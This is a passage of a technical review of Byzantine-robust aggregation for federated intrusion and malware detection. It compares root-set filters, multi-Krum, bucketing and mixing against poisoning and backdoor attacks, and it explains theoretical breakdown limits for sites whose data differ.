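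In this design, two servers run by separate organisations carry out the test. Each site splits its update into two random-looking shares and sends one to each server. The servers can jointly compute the length and the cosine, but neither can read the update. The updates are hidden because they would reveal what a site has been attacked with. An observer who could read plain updates recovered the sites' class mixes with a correlation of 0.81. The protection fails if the two servers collude, and it needs about 19 times as much communication as plain federated averaging.

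The norm multiplier decides whether the scheme is fairer than multi-Krum or about as bad. These are the results without attackers, at $\tau = -0.3$:

| Rule | Honest updates rejected | Accepted, most typical third | Accepted, most atypical third | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\kappa = 1.5$ | 43.5% | 82.4% | 33.7% | 0.688 |
| $\kappa = 2.5$ | 9.2% | 95.8% | 86.0% | 0.703 |
| $\kappa = 3.5$ | 0.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 0.708 |
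| $\kappa = 5.0$ | 0.8% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 0.708 |
| Multi-Krum | 30.0% | 93.5% | 40.7% | 0.690 |

At 1.5, the trusted reference treats atypical sites worse than multi-Krum does. At 3.5, the difference between typical and atypical sites disappears.

An operator would have to choose $\kappa$ in advance, and a short trial can mislead. In six early rounds from one seed, Aljumaily and colleagues found that the median honest update was 1.22 times as long as the root update, nine out of ten were within 1.60 times, and the longest was 2.07 times. Based on these figures, one would expect $\kappa = 1.5$ to reject somewhat more than a tenth of honest updates and $\kappa = 2.5$ to reject none. Over the full runs, these thresholds rejected 43.5 and 9.2 per cent, respectively. Honest updates must have grown relative to the root update, either later in training or with other splits of the data. The researchers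 chose 3.5, which leaves a wide margin, but they acknowledge that their results are somewhat optimistic because they also used the data behind them to choose this value.

The cosine threshold involves a harder choice, because loosening it helps attackers too. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated attackers that know both limits and stay just inside them while making the model worse. In this table, $\kappa$ is 3.5 throughout, and "clipping" means that the servers shorten every accepted update to at most the length of the root update:

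| Rule | Honest updates rejected, no attack | Macro-F1, no attack | Macro-F1, 2 of 10 attack | Macro-F1, 3 of 10 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau = 0$ | 16.5% | 0.701 | 0.677 | 0.640 |
| $\tau = -0.3$ | 0.9% | 0.708 | 0.645 | 0.571 |
| $\tau = -0.3$ with clipping | – | 0.697 | 0.665 | 0.641 |
| Multi-Krum | 30.0% | 0.690 | 0.683 | 0.693 |
| Federated averaging | 0% | 0.706 | 0.393 | 0.046 |

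The stricter threshold wrongly rejects honest updates mostly late in training. In rounds 20 to 30 it rejected about a third of them, while the looser one rejected 2 to 5 per cent. A short calculation suggests that this happens because honest updates almost cancel out once the shared model has nearly settled. Their sum is then close to zero, and so is the sum of their components along any reference direction. Unless all of those components are zero, some must be negative. A threshold of 0 rejects the sites with negative components, even though they are honest and their updates merely differ from the others.

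Neither threshold catches these attackers, which pass the test every time. What protects the model is the limit on their length. If the servers accept a set $\mathcal{A}$ of updates and $f$ of them are malicious, the attackers can move the average by at most

$$\frac{f\,\kappa\,\lVert r_t \rVert}{\lvert \mathcal{A} \rvert} .$$

With three attackers, $\kappa = 3.5$ and all ten updates accepted, this limit is 1.05 times the length of the root update. If the test rejects three honest sites, the denominator falls from 10 to 7, so each accepted attacker has more weight and the limit rises to 1.5 times. With all ten updates accepted, clipping replaces 3.5 with 1 and lowers the limit to 0.3 times, which is consistent with the recovery from 0.571 to 0.641.

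Acceptance rates do not show how much clipping reduces the influence of accepted updates. More than half of the honest updates in the calibration rounds were longer than the root update, so clipping would shorten them. The results at $\kappa = 1.5$ show that atypical sites tend to send the longest updates. If an atypical site's update is twice as long as the root update, it passes the test but loses half its influence. Without attackers, clipping lowered overall macro-F1 by only 0.011, but Aljumaily and colleagues did not measure how much each site lost.

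### Where multi-Krum was stronger, and what got past the filter

With three attackers, multi-Krum scored 0.693 and the clipped version of the new scheme 0.641. Aljumaily and colleagues recommend multi-Krum for federations that can let a server read the updates and can accept the loss of atypical sites. The comparison favours multi-Krum, though, because the attackers had studied the new scheme's limits and used a cruder attack against multi-Krum. Cao and colleagues found that an attack designed for plain Krum raised its error on the uneven digits from 10 to 91 per cent. Multi-Krum averages seven updates, which should soften such an attack, but the oilfield figures don't show how well it would withstand a prepared attacker.

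Backdoors passed the filter with an attack success rate of 1.00, the same as with no defence, because the backdoored updates were short and pointed in much the same direction as the reference. This follows from the two-part example, where the test at $\kappa = 3.5$ accepts both $(1, b)$ and $(1, -b)$ for any $b$ up to about 3.35. A filter loose enough to accept an honest update about something missing from the root set will also accept a malicious update of the same size.

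The trimmed mean, which deletes the worm's signal in the ten-site example, limited the backdoor's success rate to 0.05. Multi-Krum stopped the backdoor in five of the ten seeds and failed completely in the other five. Adding clipping, random noise and a limit on each parameter to the new scheme cut the success rate to 0.15 but lowered the clean macro-F1 to 0.680.

The same weakness appeared in other tests on intrusion data. In *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of root-set defences on three traffic datasets, FLTrust let 86 per cent of backdoored inputs through when the sites' data were very uneven ($\alpha = 0.1$). Another method, which compares how the sites' models represent their inputs, cut this to 48 per cent. When the backdoor's trigger was strong, none of the defences helped, and about 95 per cent of the inputs got through.

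Aljumaily and colleagues also tested the filter without the root set, using the previous round's combined update as the reference and $\tau = 0$. This was worse than having no defence. With two attackers out of ten, macro-F1 fell to 0.012, compared with 0.393 for plain averaging, and the filter rejected 85 per cent of honest updates. With three attackers, it rejected 97 per cent. The attackers can see the previous update and have helped to shape it. Each malicious update the filter accepts moves the next reference slightly further in their direction, until honest updates look misaligned. Even without attackers, this version rejected 21 per cent of honest updates and had a macro-F1 of 0.670.

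### Atypical sites and rare attacks

Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that multi-Krum "systematically excludes the sites that carry rare attack classes", whose data the federation needs most. Their measurements support a narrower claim, because a rare class barely raises a site's atypicality score. The training data contain roughly 970 man-in-the-middle flows, and an average site has about 17,700 flows. If an average-sized site held all the man-in-the-middle flows and otherwise matched the root set, they would make up about 5 per cent of its data, and its atypicality would be about 0.05. By contrast, a site whose data are 95 per cent attacks, all of common types, would have an atypicality of at least 0.40 if the root set keeps the sample's proportions, in which attacks are 55 per cent.

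The most atypical third therefore probably consists mainly of sites with far too much or too little of the common classes. Some of these sites may also hold most of a rare class, since the Dirichlet split is uneven for every class, but the acceptance rates do not distinguish them from the others. Multi-Krum might also drop the man-in-the-middle site because a class the model handles badly can produce a large update from few records, which the atypicality score does not capture. In FedMAST's image test, the five sites that the defence rejected most often had an ordinary class mix. An atypical class mix is one reason a site may be excluded, and the oilfield study measured it well, but how often multi-Krum drops a rare-threat site is still unknown.

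The harm was also small on average. Multi-Krum's macro-F1 was 0.018 below that of the new scheme, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of ±0.019, which just includes zero. At $\kappa = 1.5$, rejecting two thirds of the atypical sites' updates lowered macro-F1 by 0.020. The set-up helps to explain this. The split usually gives several sites a share of each class, so the model can often learn from a typical site what it would have learned from an excluded one. An atypical site's update was also still accepted in about 12 of 30 rounds, often enough for some of what the site had learned to reach the model.

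Even so, the gap could hide a serious loss. If the detector went from identifying one of the 15 classes perfectly to missing it entirely, the score would fall by about 0.067. A gap of 0.018 could therefore mean slightly weaker detection across all classes, or the complete loss of one class in about a quarter of the seeds. Aljumaily and colleagues published per-class recall for federated averaging and for their own scheme, where man-in-the-middle recall stayed at 1.00, but not for multi-Krum.

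More uneven data would probably make such a filter reject more honest sites. The oilfield study used only $\alpha = 0.5$. Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, compared two levels of unevenness on handwritten digits, with 50 sites, a fifth of them malicious. Their server tests each update on 1,000 clean images and compares its direction and length with those of the other updates. It kept 90.3 per cent of honest updates at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 76.9 per cent at the more uneven $\alpha = 0.1$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, weighting sites by trust without rejecting any gave slightly better accuracy than filtering, 96.4 per cent against 95.3, even though it included every malicious update. Shrestha and Joshi note that their rates do not show which honest sites the filter rejected.

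The largest gap is that the test included no attacks the servers had never seen. Aljumaily and colleagues stratified the root set over the classes, so it contained all 14 types of attack, including the two rare ones. When an honest site had man-in-the-middle traffic, the servers could check its update against a reference that already covered that attack. The finding that $\kappa = 3.5$ treats atypical sites fairly holds under that condition. A real operator could capture known attacks on a testbed, as the paper proposes, but not a malware family that has so far appeared at a single site.

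Experiments with incomplete root sets only partly show what would happen. In *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026) weighted updates by their agreement with a root update. They used a ten-class image task in which 60 per cent of the sites had flipped their labels. With two of the ten classes in the root set, the model never got above 16 per cent accuracy. With five, it peaked at 82.8 per cent and ended at 63.6, compared with 83.5 for a full root set of the same size. The drop at the end may have little to do with the missing classes, though, since a smaller root set that covered all ten ended at 62.2 per cent. The honest sites also had identical class mixes, so no site was the only one with data from a missing class.

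The norm bound could become the obstacle for a site that is alone. As the model learns the root set, the root update shrinks, and the bound shrinks with it. A site with an unknown malware family keeps sending long updates because the model still misclassifies its records. Its update might pass in round 5 at twice the length of the reference, then fail in round 25 at five times the length. The filter would then start rejecting the site when the new family was the main thing left to learn. To check this, Aljumaily and colleagues would need to give all the flows of one attack type to a single site, remove that type from the root set, and measure how well the shared model detects it at the other nine sites.

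## A theorem on how much difference between sites robust training can bear

The oilfield filter was fair to atypical sites when its root set covered every attack. An aggregation rule that works from the updates alone needs no root set, but *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on what any such rule can achieve. The more the honest sites differ, the smaller the share of malicious sites a rule can withstand, and some error remains even below that share.

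### Gradient dissimilarity

The theorem is about the sites' gradients rather than their updates. Site $i$'s gradient, $\nabla L_i(w)$, is the rate at which its average error $L_i$ changes with each parameter of the current model $w$. If a site takes one training step on all its data, its update is the negative of its gradient times the step length, so sites with different gradients send different updates.

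Let $H$ be the set of honest sites and $L_H$ their average error. The sites satisfy $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity if, at every $w$,

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert \nabla L_i(w)-\nabla L_H(w)\rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\lVert \nabla L_H(w)\rVert^2 .$$

The left side is the variance of the honest gradients, meaning their average squared distance from their mean. The right side bounds this variance by a constant, $G^2$, plus a term that grows with the mean gradient. At the best shared model the mean gradient is zero, so $G$ limits how much the honest sites' gradients can still differ when training can no longer reduce their average loss. Away from that point, $B$ limits the additional disagreement relative to the size of the mean gradient.

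Most earlier proofs used $G$ alone, and Allouah and colleagues use a small example to show why that fails. Two sites fit a model with one parameter, $w$. The first site's gradient is $w$, and the second site's is always 0 because its loss does not depend on $w$. The variance is $w^2/4$, which exceeds any fixed $G^2$ once $w$ is large enough. But the squared mean gradient is also $w^2/4$, so the bound holds with equality when $G=0$ and $B=1$.

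A site with a rare threat creates the same kind of imbalance. Suppose the shared model has only a worm left to learn, and one of nine honest sites has all the worm traffic. If that site's gradient is $g$ and the others' are 0, the mean is $g/9$ and the variance is 8 times the mean's squared length, so $B^2 = 8$. If the model also has a lot left to learn from traffic common to all the sites, the mean gradient is longer and a smaller $B$ is enough.

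### The breakdown point and the error that remains

Suppose $f$ of $n$ sites are malicious, fewer than half. The theorem assumes that the average honest error is smooth and bowl-shaped, with curvature of at least $\mu$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest amount by which a method's final model can exceed the lowest possible average honest error. A method can guarantee a finite $\varepsilon$ only if

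$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}, \qquad\text{and then}\qquad \varepsilon \;\ge\; \frac{f\,G^2}{8\mu\,\bigl(n-2f-B^2 f\bigr)} .$$

The share $1/(2+B^2)$ is the breakdown point. Once the malicious share reaches it, every method has arbitrarily large error on some federation within the same limits $G$ and $B$. A method may still do well on a particular federation, but $G$ and $B$ alone are not enough to guarantee that.

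For ten sites the formulas give these values, with the error bounds in units of $G^2/(8\mu)$:

| $B$ | Breakdown point | Most attackers among ten sites | Least error, 1 attacker | Least error, 2 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 0.143 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1 | 0.25 | no limit |
| 3 | 1/11 | 0 | no limit | no limit |

At $B=1$, a second attacker raises the unavoidable error three and a half times. At $B=2$ it removes the guarantee altogether.

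The error of a neural network is not bowl-shaped, so for networks Allouah and colleagues bound the squared length of the mean honest gradient at the final model. This bound has the same form, with $4$ in place of $8\mu$. They also proved that the limits are close to the best possible. A rule with ideal properties would reach four times the lower bound, with the same breakdown point. No known rule is quite ideal, and all of them lose their guarantees at a lower malicious share.

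$B$ is hard to estimate for a real federation. If every site's error is convex, $B^2 = 2L_{\max}/\mu - 1$ is large enough, where $L_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature of any single site's error. If $L_{\max}$ is five times $\mu$, this gives $B=3$, though a smaller $B$ might be enough.

In experiments, too, the practical limit was well below one half. Allouah and colleagues trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits with ten honest sites, each holding images of only one digit, and one to nine attackers that reversed the sign of their updates. They tested the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, which picks the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. All four failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the sites. In the theorem, a breakdown point of a quarter corresponds to $B^2=2$. The experiments don't prove that the theorem's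 limit caused the failures, because none of the four rules is optimal.

### Two possible worlds

The proof relies on an ambiguity that Karimireddy, He and Jaggi described in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020). A strange update may come from an attacker or from an honest site with specialised and valuable data, and "it is impossible for the server to distinguish between the two situations". They derived a lower bound from this for the case $B=0$. Allouah and colleagues extended the bound with a construction that fits a new malware family well.

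Suppose one of ten sites is malicious, and the parameter $w$ sets how strongly the detector flags files from the new family. The detector does not flag them at $w=0$ and flags them firmly at $w=z$.

- Site 1 has such files and labels them as malware. Its error is $\frac{\alpha}{2}(w-z)^2$.
- Site 10 has similar files and labels them harmless. Its error is $\frac{\alpha}{2}w^2$.
- The other eight sites have almost nothing like them. Their error is $\frac{1}{2K}w^2$, where a large $K$ means that they hardly care.

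In one world, site 10 is the attacker and is hiding the malware. In the other, site 1 is the attacker and has labelled a harmless program as malware to flood analysts with false alarms. The server receives the same updates in every round in both worlds, so it must produce the same model in both.

The right answers differ, however. If site 1 is lying, the best value for the honest sites is $w=0$. If site 10 is lying, the best value is $w^* = \alpha z/(\alpha + 8/K)$, which is close to $z$ when $K$ is large. Whatever $w$ the server chooses is at least $w^*/2$ away from one of the two. The honest error has the same curvature $c = (\alpha+8/K)/9$ in both worlds, so in one of them the server's excess error is at least

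$$\frac{c}{2}\left(\frac{w^*}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{c\,(w^*)^2}{8}.$$

The size of the error depends on how far apart the two answers can be, which $G$ and $B$ limit. As $K$ grows, the $B^2$ required for the honest sites to meet the condition rises towards 8, so a $B^2$ of at least 8 allows any $K$. In that case, Allouah and colleagues let $z^2$ grow in proportion to $K$, and the error has no upper limit. A smaller $B^2$ caps $K$, which leads to the error bound above. At $B^2=8$ the breakdown point is $1/10$, which is exactly the fraction of attackers when one of ten sites is malicious.

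The same arithmetic applies when $k$ of $h$ honest sites have the new family and the rest have no evidence either way. Then $B^2=(h-k)/k$ and the breakdown point is $k/(h+k)$. The malicious share $f/(h+f)$ stays below this only if $f<k$, so the honest sites that have the family must outnumber the attackers. In CELEST's thirty-site test, going from one helper site to five raised the number of attackers needed from one to five, which fits this result. CELEST used ordinary averaging and its attackers amplified their updates, so the close match may be partly luck.

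Karimireddy and colleagues tried to avoid their own lower bound by using large models. If a network has enough parameters to fit every honest site's data at once, all honest gradients are zero at the best model, so $G=0$ and the remaining error can shrink to zero. But their proof also requires $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the malicious share and $c$ is a constant of the rule. With $c=1$ and a tenth of sites malicious, $B^2$ must be below about 0.17. A larger model also does not help an honest site that is the only one with evidence. In the malware example, $G$ is already 0 when the other sites have no evidence, and the server still cannot tell which sites are malicious.

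### Averaging before the robust rule

Robust rules can lose a lot of accuracy well below these limits, even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on handwritten digits at 20 honest sites. They sorted the images by digit and made each digit rarer than the one before. Plain averaging reached 98.8 per cent accuracy. Krum reached 89.9, the geometric median 82.6 and the coordinate-wise median 80.4, which amounts to learning only the two or three most common digits.

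Their remedy is bucketing. In each round the server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of $s$, averages each bucket and passes the averages to the robust rule. Each average mixes several sites' data, so the variance between the averages is lower than between the original updates by a factor of $s$. However, one attacker spoils a whole bucket, so the malicious share can rise by the same factor. With buckets of two, accuracy recovered from 80.4 to 95.6 per cent for the coordinate-wise median and from 82.6 to 97.3 per cent for the geometric median. The remaining errors could be on the rarest digits.

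In the ten-site worm example, bucketing preserves some of the signal from three infected sites, but not from one or two. The server forms five buckets of two, and the median returns the third-largest average. If three sites send +1 for the worm and seven send 0, the three fall in different buckets two times in three, which makes the median 0.5. Otherwise the median is 0. Over many rounds the result averages 0.33, close to the true mean of 0.3, whereas the plain median would return 0 every time. With only one or two infected sites, at most two buckets have a nonzero average, so the median is still always 0.

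*Fixing by Mixing* offers an alternative without the shuffling. The server replaces each update by the average of its $n-f$ nearest neighbours, itself included, and then applies a robust rule. After this mixing, even a rule that keeps a single update, such as Krum, returns something that represents many sites. Tests on handwritten digits with very uneven data ($\alpha=0.1$) used 17 sites, four of them malicious. The table gives the best accuracy that each rule reached during training, under whichever of five attacks hurt it most:

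| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0 per cent. Mixing helped every rule, while bucketing made the geometric median worse.

Mixing does not help preserve a lone site's signal. In the worm example with $f=3$, each update becomes the average of seven. The nine ordinary sites stay at 0 because they have enough neighbours at 0. The infected site is averaged with six zeros and falls from 1 to $1/7$, and the median then removes what is left. A plain mean after mixing would give only 0.014, compared with 0.1 without mixing. The ordinary sites' averages start to include the signal only when more than $f$ sites send it.

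This follows from what the field means by robustness. *Fixing by Mixing* calls a rule $F$ $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for every set $S$ of $n-f$ updates with mean $\bar u_S$,

$$\lVert F(u_1,\dots,u_n)-\bar u_S\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert u_i-\bar u_S\rVert^2 .$$

The rule's error must be at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the updates in $S$, whichever sites are honest. A smaller $\kappa$ is better, but $\kappa$ cannot be below $f/(n-2f)$. Suppose $f=1$ and $S$ is the nine sites that send 0. Their variance is 0, so the rule must return 0 whatever its $\kappa$, and the worm has no effect on the result under any rule that meets this standard. Real ordinary sites differ a little from each other, which allows the rule some error, but only in proportion to their variance.

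The coefficient $\kappa$ also affects the speed of training. In the upper bound that Allouah and colleagues proved for bowl-shaped errors, strong differences between sites slow training to $1-\kappa B^2$ times the speed it would otherwise have. With ten sites, one attacker and $B=2$, even the smallest possible $\kappa$, $1/8$, would double the number of rounds the guarantee requires. They leave open whether a better method could avoid this slowdown.

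### When the plain mean does better

The theorem allows attackers to send anything. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that plain averaging can beat the robust rules against weaker attackers who only flip labels.

Let $\xi$ be the largest distance between an honest site's gradient and the honest mean, and let $A$ be the largest distance between a poisoned site's gradient and that mean. Under some standard assumptions about training, averaging all the gradients leaves an error of order $\delta^2A^2$, where $\delta$ is the share of sites that are malicious. A robust rule leaves an error of order $\rho^2\xi^2$, where $\rho$ is a constant of the rule. Because the server can't tell which sites are honest, $\rho$ is at least the smaller of $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ and 1.

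When honest sites hold different classes, $A$ and $\xi$ are of similar size, because a false label moves a site's gradient about as far as a true label from another class would. A poisoned site therefore stands out no more than the honest ones do. The mean's error is of order $\delta^2\xi^2$, the lowest that any method can guarantee, and the trimmed mean's is of order $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$. Constants aside, the trimmed mean's error is 1.6 times the mean's when a tenth of sites are poisoned and 25 times when four tenths are. The mean has no breakdown point here, because $A$ limits the damage however many sites are poisoned.

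This condition mattered a great deal in the experiments. Peng and colleagues split image data among ten sites, one of them poisoned, in three ways. When all sites had the same mix of digits, the mean was clearly worse than the robust rules for a simple classifier, though most rules did about equally well for a neural network. With a moderately uneven split ($\alpha=1$), rules designed to drop outliers were still among the best. The mean came first in every test only when each class belonged to a single site, and even then it was less accurate than without an attack.

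That last split made every honest site the sole holder of a class, so it is the closest of the three to a federation of rare-threat sites. A robust rule there discards more honest knowledge than poison. But an operator could not safely conclude that averaging is enough, because a hijacked site can do more than relabel its files. CELEST's attackers also amplified their updates. Capping every update at a fixed length would keep $A$ bounded, but such a cap didn't stop five attackers in CELEST's test.

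### Newer aggregation rules

Rules published since then do better against particular attacks, within the same limit. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, started from a weakness of clipping, which shortens distant updates but still counts them. If all the attackers pull the same way, their shortened updates add up to a bias. The new rule gives distant updates no weight. From a starting estimate $v$, the server repeats

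$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,\lVert u_i - v\rVert \le \tau}(u_i - v).$$

Once $v$ is close to the honest mean, the threshold is $\tau^2 \approx \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}V$, where $V$ is the variance of the honest updates, which the server estimates using medians. One test used handwritten digits and 20 sites, six of them malicious, with 70 per cent of the data sorted by digit. Accuracy stayed at 92 per cent or above under six attacks. With each of six other rules, accuracy fell to about 10 per cent under at least one of these attacks.

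The paper gives this rule a breakdown point of one half, which is consistent with the theorem. The proof assumes a fixed limit on the differences between honest sites, which is the case $B=0$, where the theorem also allows one half. The test also had no rare-threat sites, because the unsorted 30 per cent of the data gave every site some of each digit.

A larger $\delta$ makes the rule stricter on atypical sites. With $\delta=0.1$, the rule keeps updates up to three times the typical honest distance from the mean. When the number of attackers is unknown, the paper suggests assuming the most that the rule can withstand, which is nine among 20 sites. The threshold then shrinks to about 1.1 times the typical distance, and the rule would ignore an honest site at 1.5 times that distance.

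The same paper found limits to averaging beforehand. With buckets of two, every rule failed when more than four of the 20 sites were attackers. Mixing stopped working when more than 80 per cent of the data was sorted by digit, because attackers were then among the nearest neighbours of honest sites. Mixing also improves the proven bound on $\kappa$ only if the malicious share is below $\kappa/(8+9\kappa)$, which is always less than one ninth.

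Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, used the history of training instead. Their server finds the main directions in which the shared model has recently moved, runs Krum on the part of each update that lies along those directions, and rejects updates with too much left over. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with very uneven data ($\alpha=0.1$) and ten sites per round. The results, with two attackers where there is an attack, are accuracies averaged over the whole of training:

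| Rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Attack designed for history-based defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpectralKrum | 44.5% | 39.0% | 49.7% |
| Krum | 26.8% | 27.3% | 26.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7% | 50.4% | 51.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.8% | 57.1% | 39.6% |

SpectralKrum improved greatly on Krum but did worse than the geometric median under flipped labels. Tripathi and colleagues explain that falsely labelled data produce updates along the usual directions, so the filter has nothing outside those directions to detect. The filter may also penalize honest updates from a site that sees rare threats, because an update about a malware family absent from past rounds may point in a direction those rounds lack.

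### Why crude attacks can stay easy to detect

*TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with the theorem. Its server reduces each update to a few statistics, such as its length, each layer's share of that length and how many of its entries are close to zero. It then flags sites whose statistics are far from the median. When 10 of 50 sites reversed the sign of their updates, detection precision did not fall as differences between sites grew. It was 0.80 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.81 at $\alpha=0.1$.

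The theorem concerns the worst possible attacker, whereas these attackers made no effort to look honest. Reversing or enlarging an update can leave an unusual statistical trace, however varied the honest sites are. The attacker in the two-worlds argument leaves no such trace, because it trains normally on false labels and behaves just as an honest site with those data would. Mahdavi and colleagues did test an attacker that imitates honest statistics. Matching those statistics closely reduced its alignment with the intended harmful direction from 0.33 to 0.07. This result is encouraging for the defence, but it covers only one way of disguising an update, and the proof does not depend on any particular method.

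Precision, the share of flagged sites that are malicious, also differs from what the theorem addresses and is a poor guide to the resulting model. Accuracy in the same runs fell from 67.8 to 30.6 per cent as the data became more uneven. Mahdavi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from such data, but the comparison included no run without attackers, so the effect of uneven data is hard to separate from that of the attacks.

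If 0.80 is precision in the usual sense, then with ten attackers there are at most 2.5 false alarms per round, which is about 6 per cent of the 40 honest sites. There is some reason to doubt that 0.80 is precision in that sense. The figure hardly changed when the detection threshold went from 2.5 to 10, and a detector that flagged no sites would also classify 80 per cent of them correctly, because 80 per cent are honest.

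### What the theorem leaves out

The two-worlds argument works only if the server knows nothing beyond what the sites send. One verified sample of the new malware family would show which site is lying. That sample can come from a root set that covers the family, a threat-intelligence service, or an analyst who examines the file. Knowledge about the sites could also help. The proof treats all sites as equally likely to be malicious, but an operator may have good reason to trust one it has audited.

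The theorem also measures average error, which can hide the loss of a whole class just as overall accuracy does. A method could nearly reach the best possible average and still provide no protection against a rare malware family. A high error bound also does not mean that a method must do badly on rare classes, since the errors could just as well be on common traffic.

The average covers only data the sites already hold. If eight of the nine honest sites have never encountered the malware, their error does not change when the shared model learns to detect it, even though they may face it next month. The theorem therefore leaves out the main reason for joining a security federation, which is protection against attacks a site has not yet encountered.

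## Malware detection across devices that have met different malware families

An early study, *Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices* (Rey, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues, 2021), tested the shared detector on a device that took no part in training. It also compared averaging with robust rules, using sites that had not all met the same malware.

### Nine devices and two botnets

Their traffic came from N-BaIoT, a dataset that Meidan, Bohadana and colleagues (*N-BaIoT*, 2018) recorded in a laboratory. They infected nine commercial devices (two doorbells, a thermostat, a baby monitor, four security cameras and a webcam) with malware from two families, BASHLITE and Mirai. A malware family is a group of malicious files that derive from the same source code. Both families add devices to botnets, networks of hijacked machines that an attacker controls. Each record describes one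 packet by 115 statistics on the size, number and timing of recent packets.

Meidan and colleagues list BASHLITE infections for all nine devices, but no Mirai infection for the Ennio doorbell or the Samsung webcam. These two have about 320,000 attack records each, while the other seven have between 738,000 and 969,000. This difference between sites is more natural than one produced by a Dirichlet split, because it did not come from assigning records at random. But it reflects what happened in one laboratory, so it is weak evidence of which devices Mirai infects in practice.

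Rey and colleagues set up eight sites with one device each and kept the ninth for testing. They left out each device in turn and repeated each arrangement five times, which gave 45 runs. Every device received the same number of records and the same share of attack traffic. The thermostat had only 13,113 normal records, so each had to appear about seven times when normal traffic made up 95 per cent of 100,000 records.

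### Results on a device left out of training

The supervised detector was a small neural network that learned from labelled normal and attack traffic. The unsupervised one was an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and then reconstructs it. It trained only on normal traffic, so a record it reconstructed poorly was suspicious. Each site computed an alarm threshold as the mean reconstruction error on its own normal traffic plus one standard deviation, and the server averaged the thresholds.

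The table gives the results on the left-out device. The supervised figures are for data with 95 per cent normal traffic.

| Detector and measure | One site alone | Shared, combined in 30 rounds | Shared, combined after every batch | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, attacks detected | 97.79% | 99.55% | 99.82% | 99.81% |
| Supervised, normal traffic passed | 98.63% | 99.42% | 99.36% | 99.40% |
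| Unsupervised, attacks detected | 87.77% | 99.98% | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| Unsupervised, normal traffic passed | 59.66% | 92.61% | 91.78% | 92.76% |

Sharing helped the autoencoder most. A model from a single site raised false alarms on 40 per cent of an unfamiliar device's normal packets. The shared models did so on about 8 per cent, which is still high. Meidan and colleagues, who trained a separate autoencoder for each device, had false alarms on 5 to 7 per cent of single packets. They reduced the average to 0.7 per cent by taking a majority vote over 20 to 82 packets. An autoencoder needs no malware samples, so the malware families a site has met do not affect its training.

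The supervised results also give some indication of how alike the two families are. In seven of the nine arrangements, the left-out device had Mirai traffic, while two of the eight remaining sites had none. If every device had about 320,000 BASHLITE records, Mirai made up about 62 per cent of the attack traffic on the devices that had both families. If those two sites' own models had missed all of it, the average detection rate for sites working alone would have dropped by about $\tfrac{7}{9}\times\tfrac{2}{8}\times 62 \approx 12$ percentage points. The models missed only 2.2 per cent of attacks in total. So even if every miss was a Mirai packet at one of these two models, they caught roughly four fifths of the Mirai traffic after training on BASHLITE alone.

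N-BaIoT is a mild test of sharing knowledge about a new family because its two botnets, Mirai and BASHLITE, both scan for vulnerable devices and flood their targets with packets. Meidan and colleagues note that BASHLITE's code also appears in other malware. In CELEST, one university had data only on Mirai, while the other malware stole data. The university's local model was much weaker on the malware it was not trained on.

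### One malicious site among eight

Rey and colleagues then made one, two or three of the eight sites malicious. They tested only the supervised detector, on data with 95 per cent normal traffic. In one attack, the malicious sites flipped all their labels. In the other two, they altered their models, either to reverse the direction of training or to cancel out what the sites had learned. The server combined the models using plain averaging, the coordinate-wise median, or a trimmed mean that dropped one or two values at each end. It also tried the trimmed mean that dropped two values together with an early version of bucketing.

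Under plain averaging, one malicious site using either kind of model alteration was enough to make the detector consistently classify every packet the same way. Its F1 score for the attack class was about 10 per cent if it classified every packet as an attack and 0 if it classified none as attacks.

The median was the best rule overall, but it was unreliable. With one malicious site, its average F1 was 90 per cent under label flipping and 92 per cent under model cancelling, but in both cases the worst of the 45 runs scored 0. If the good runs scored close to 100, an average of 90 means that four or five runs scored 0. With three label-flipping sites, the average was about 14 per cent. The trimmed means failed when there were more malicious sites than values dropped at each end, and under label flipping they could also fall to 0 with only one malicious site.

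Averaging did better than the robust rules under label flipping, which fits Peng and colleagues' later analysis of sites that differ a lot. Rey and colleagues concluded that the rules they tested offer too little protection when more than a quarter of sites are malicious. They left testing Krum for future work.

### What the merged attack class hides

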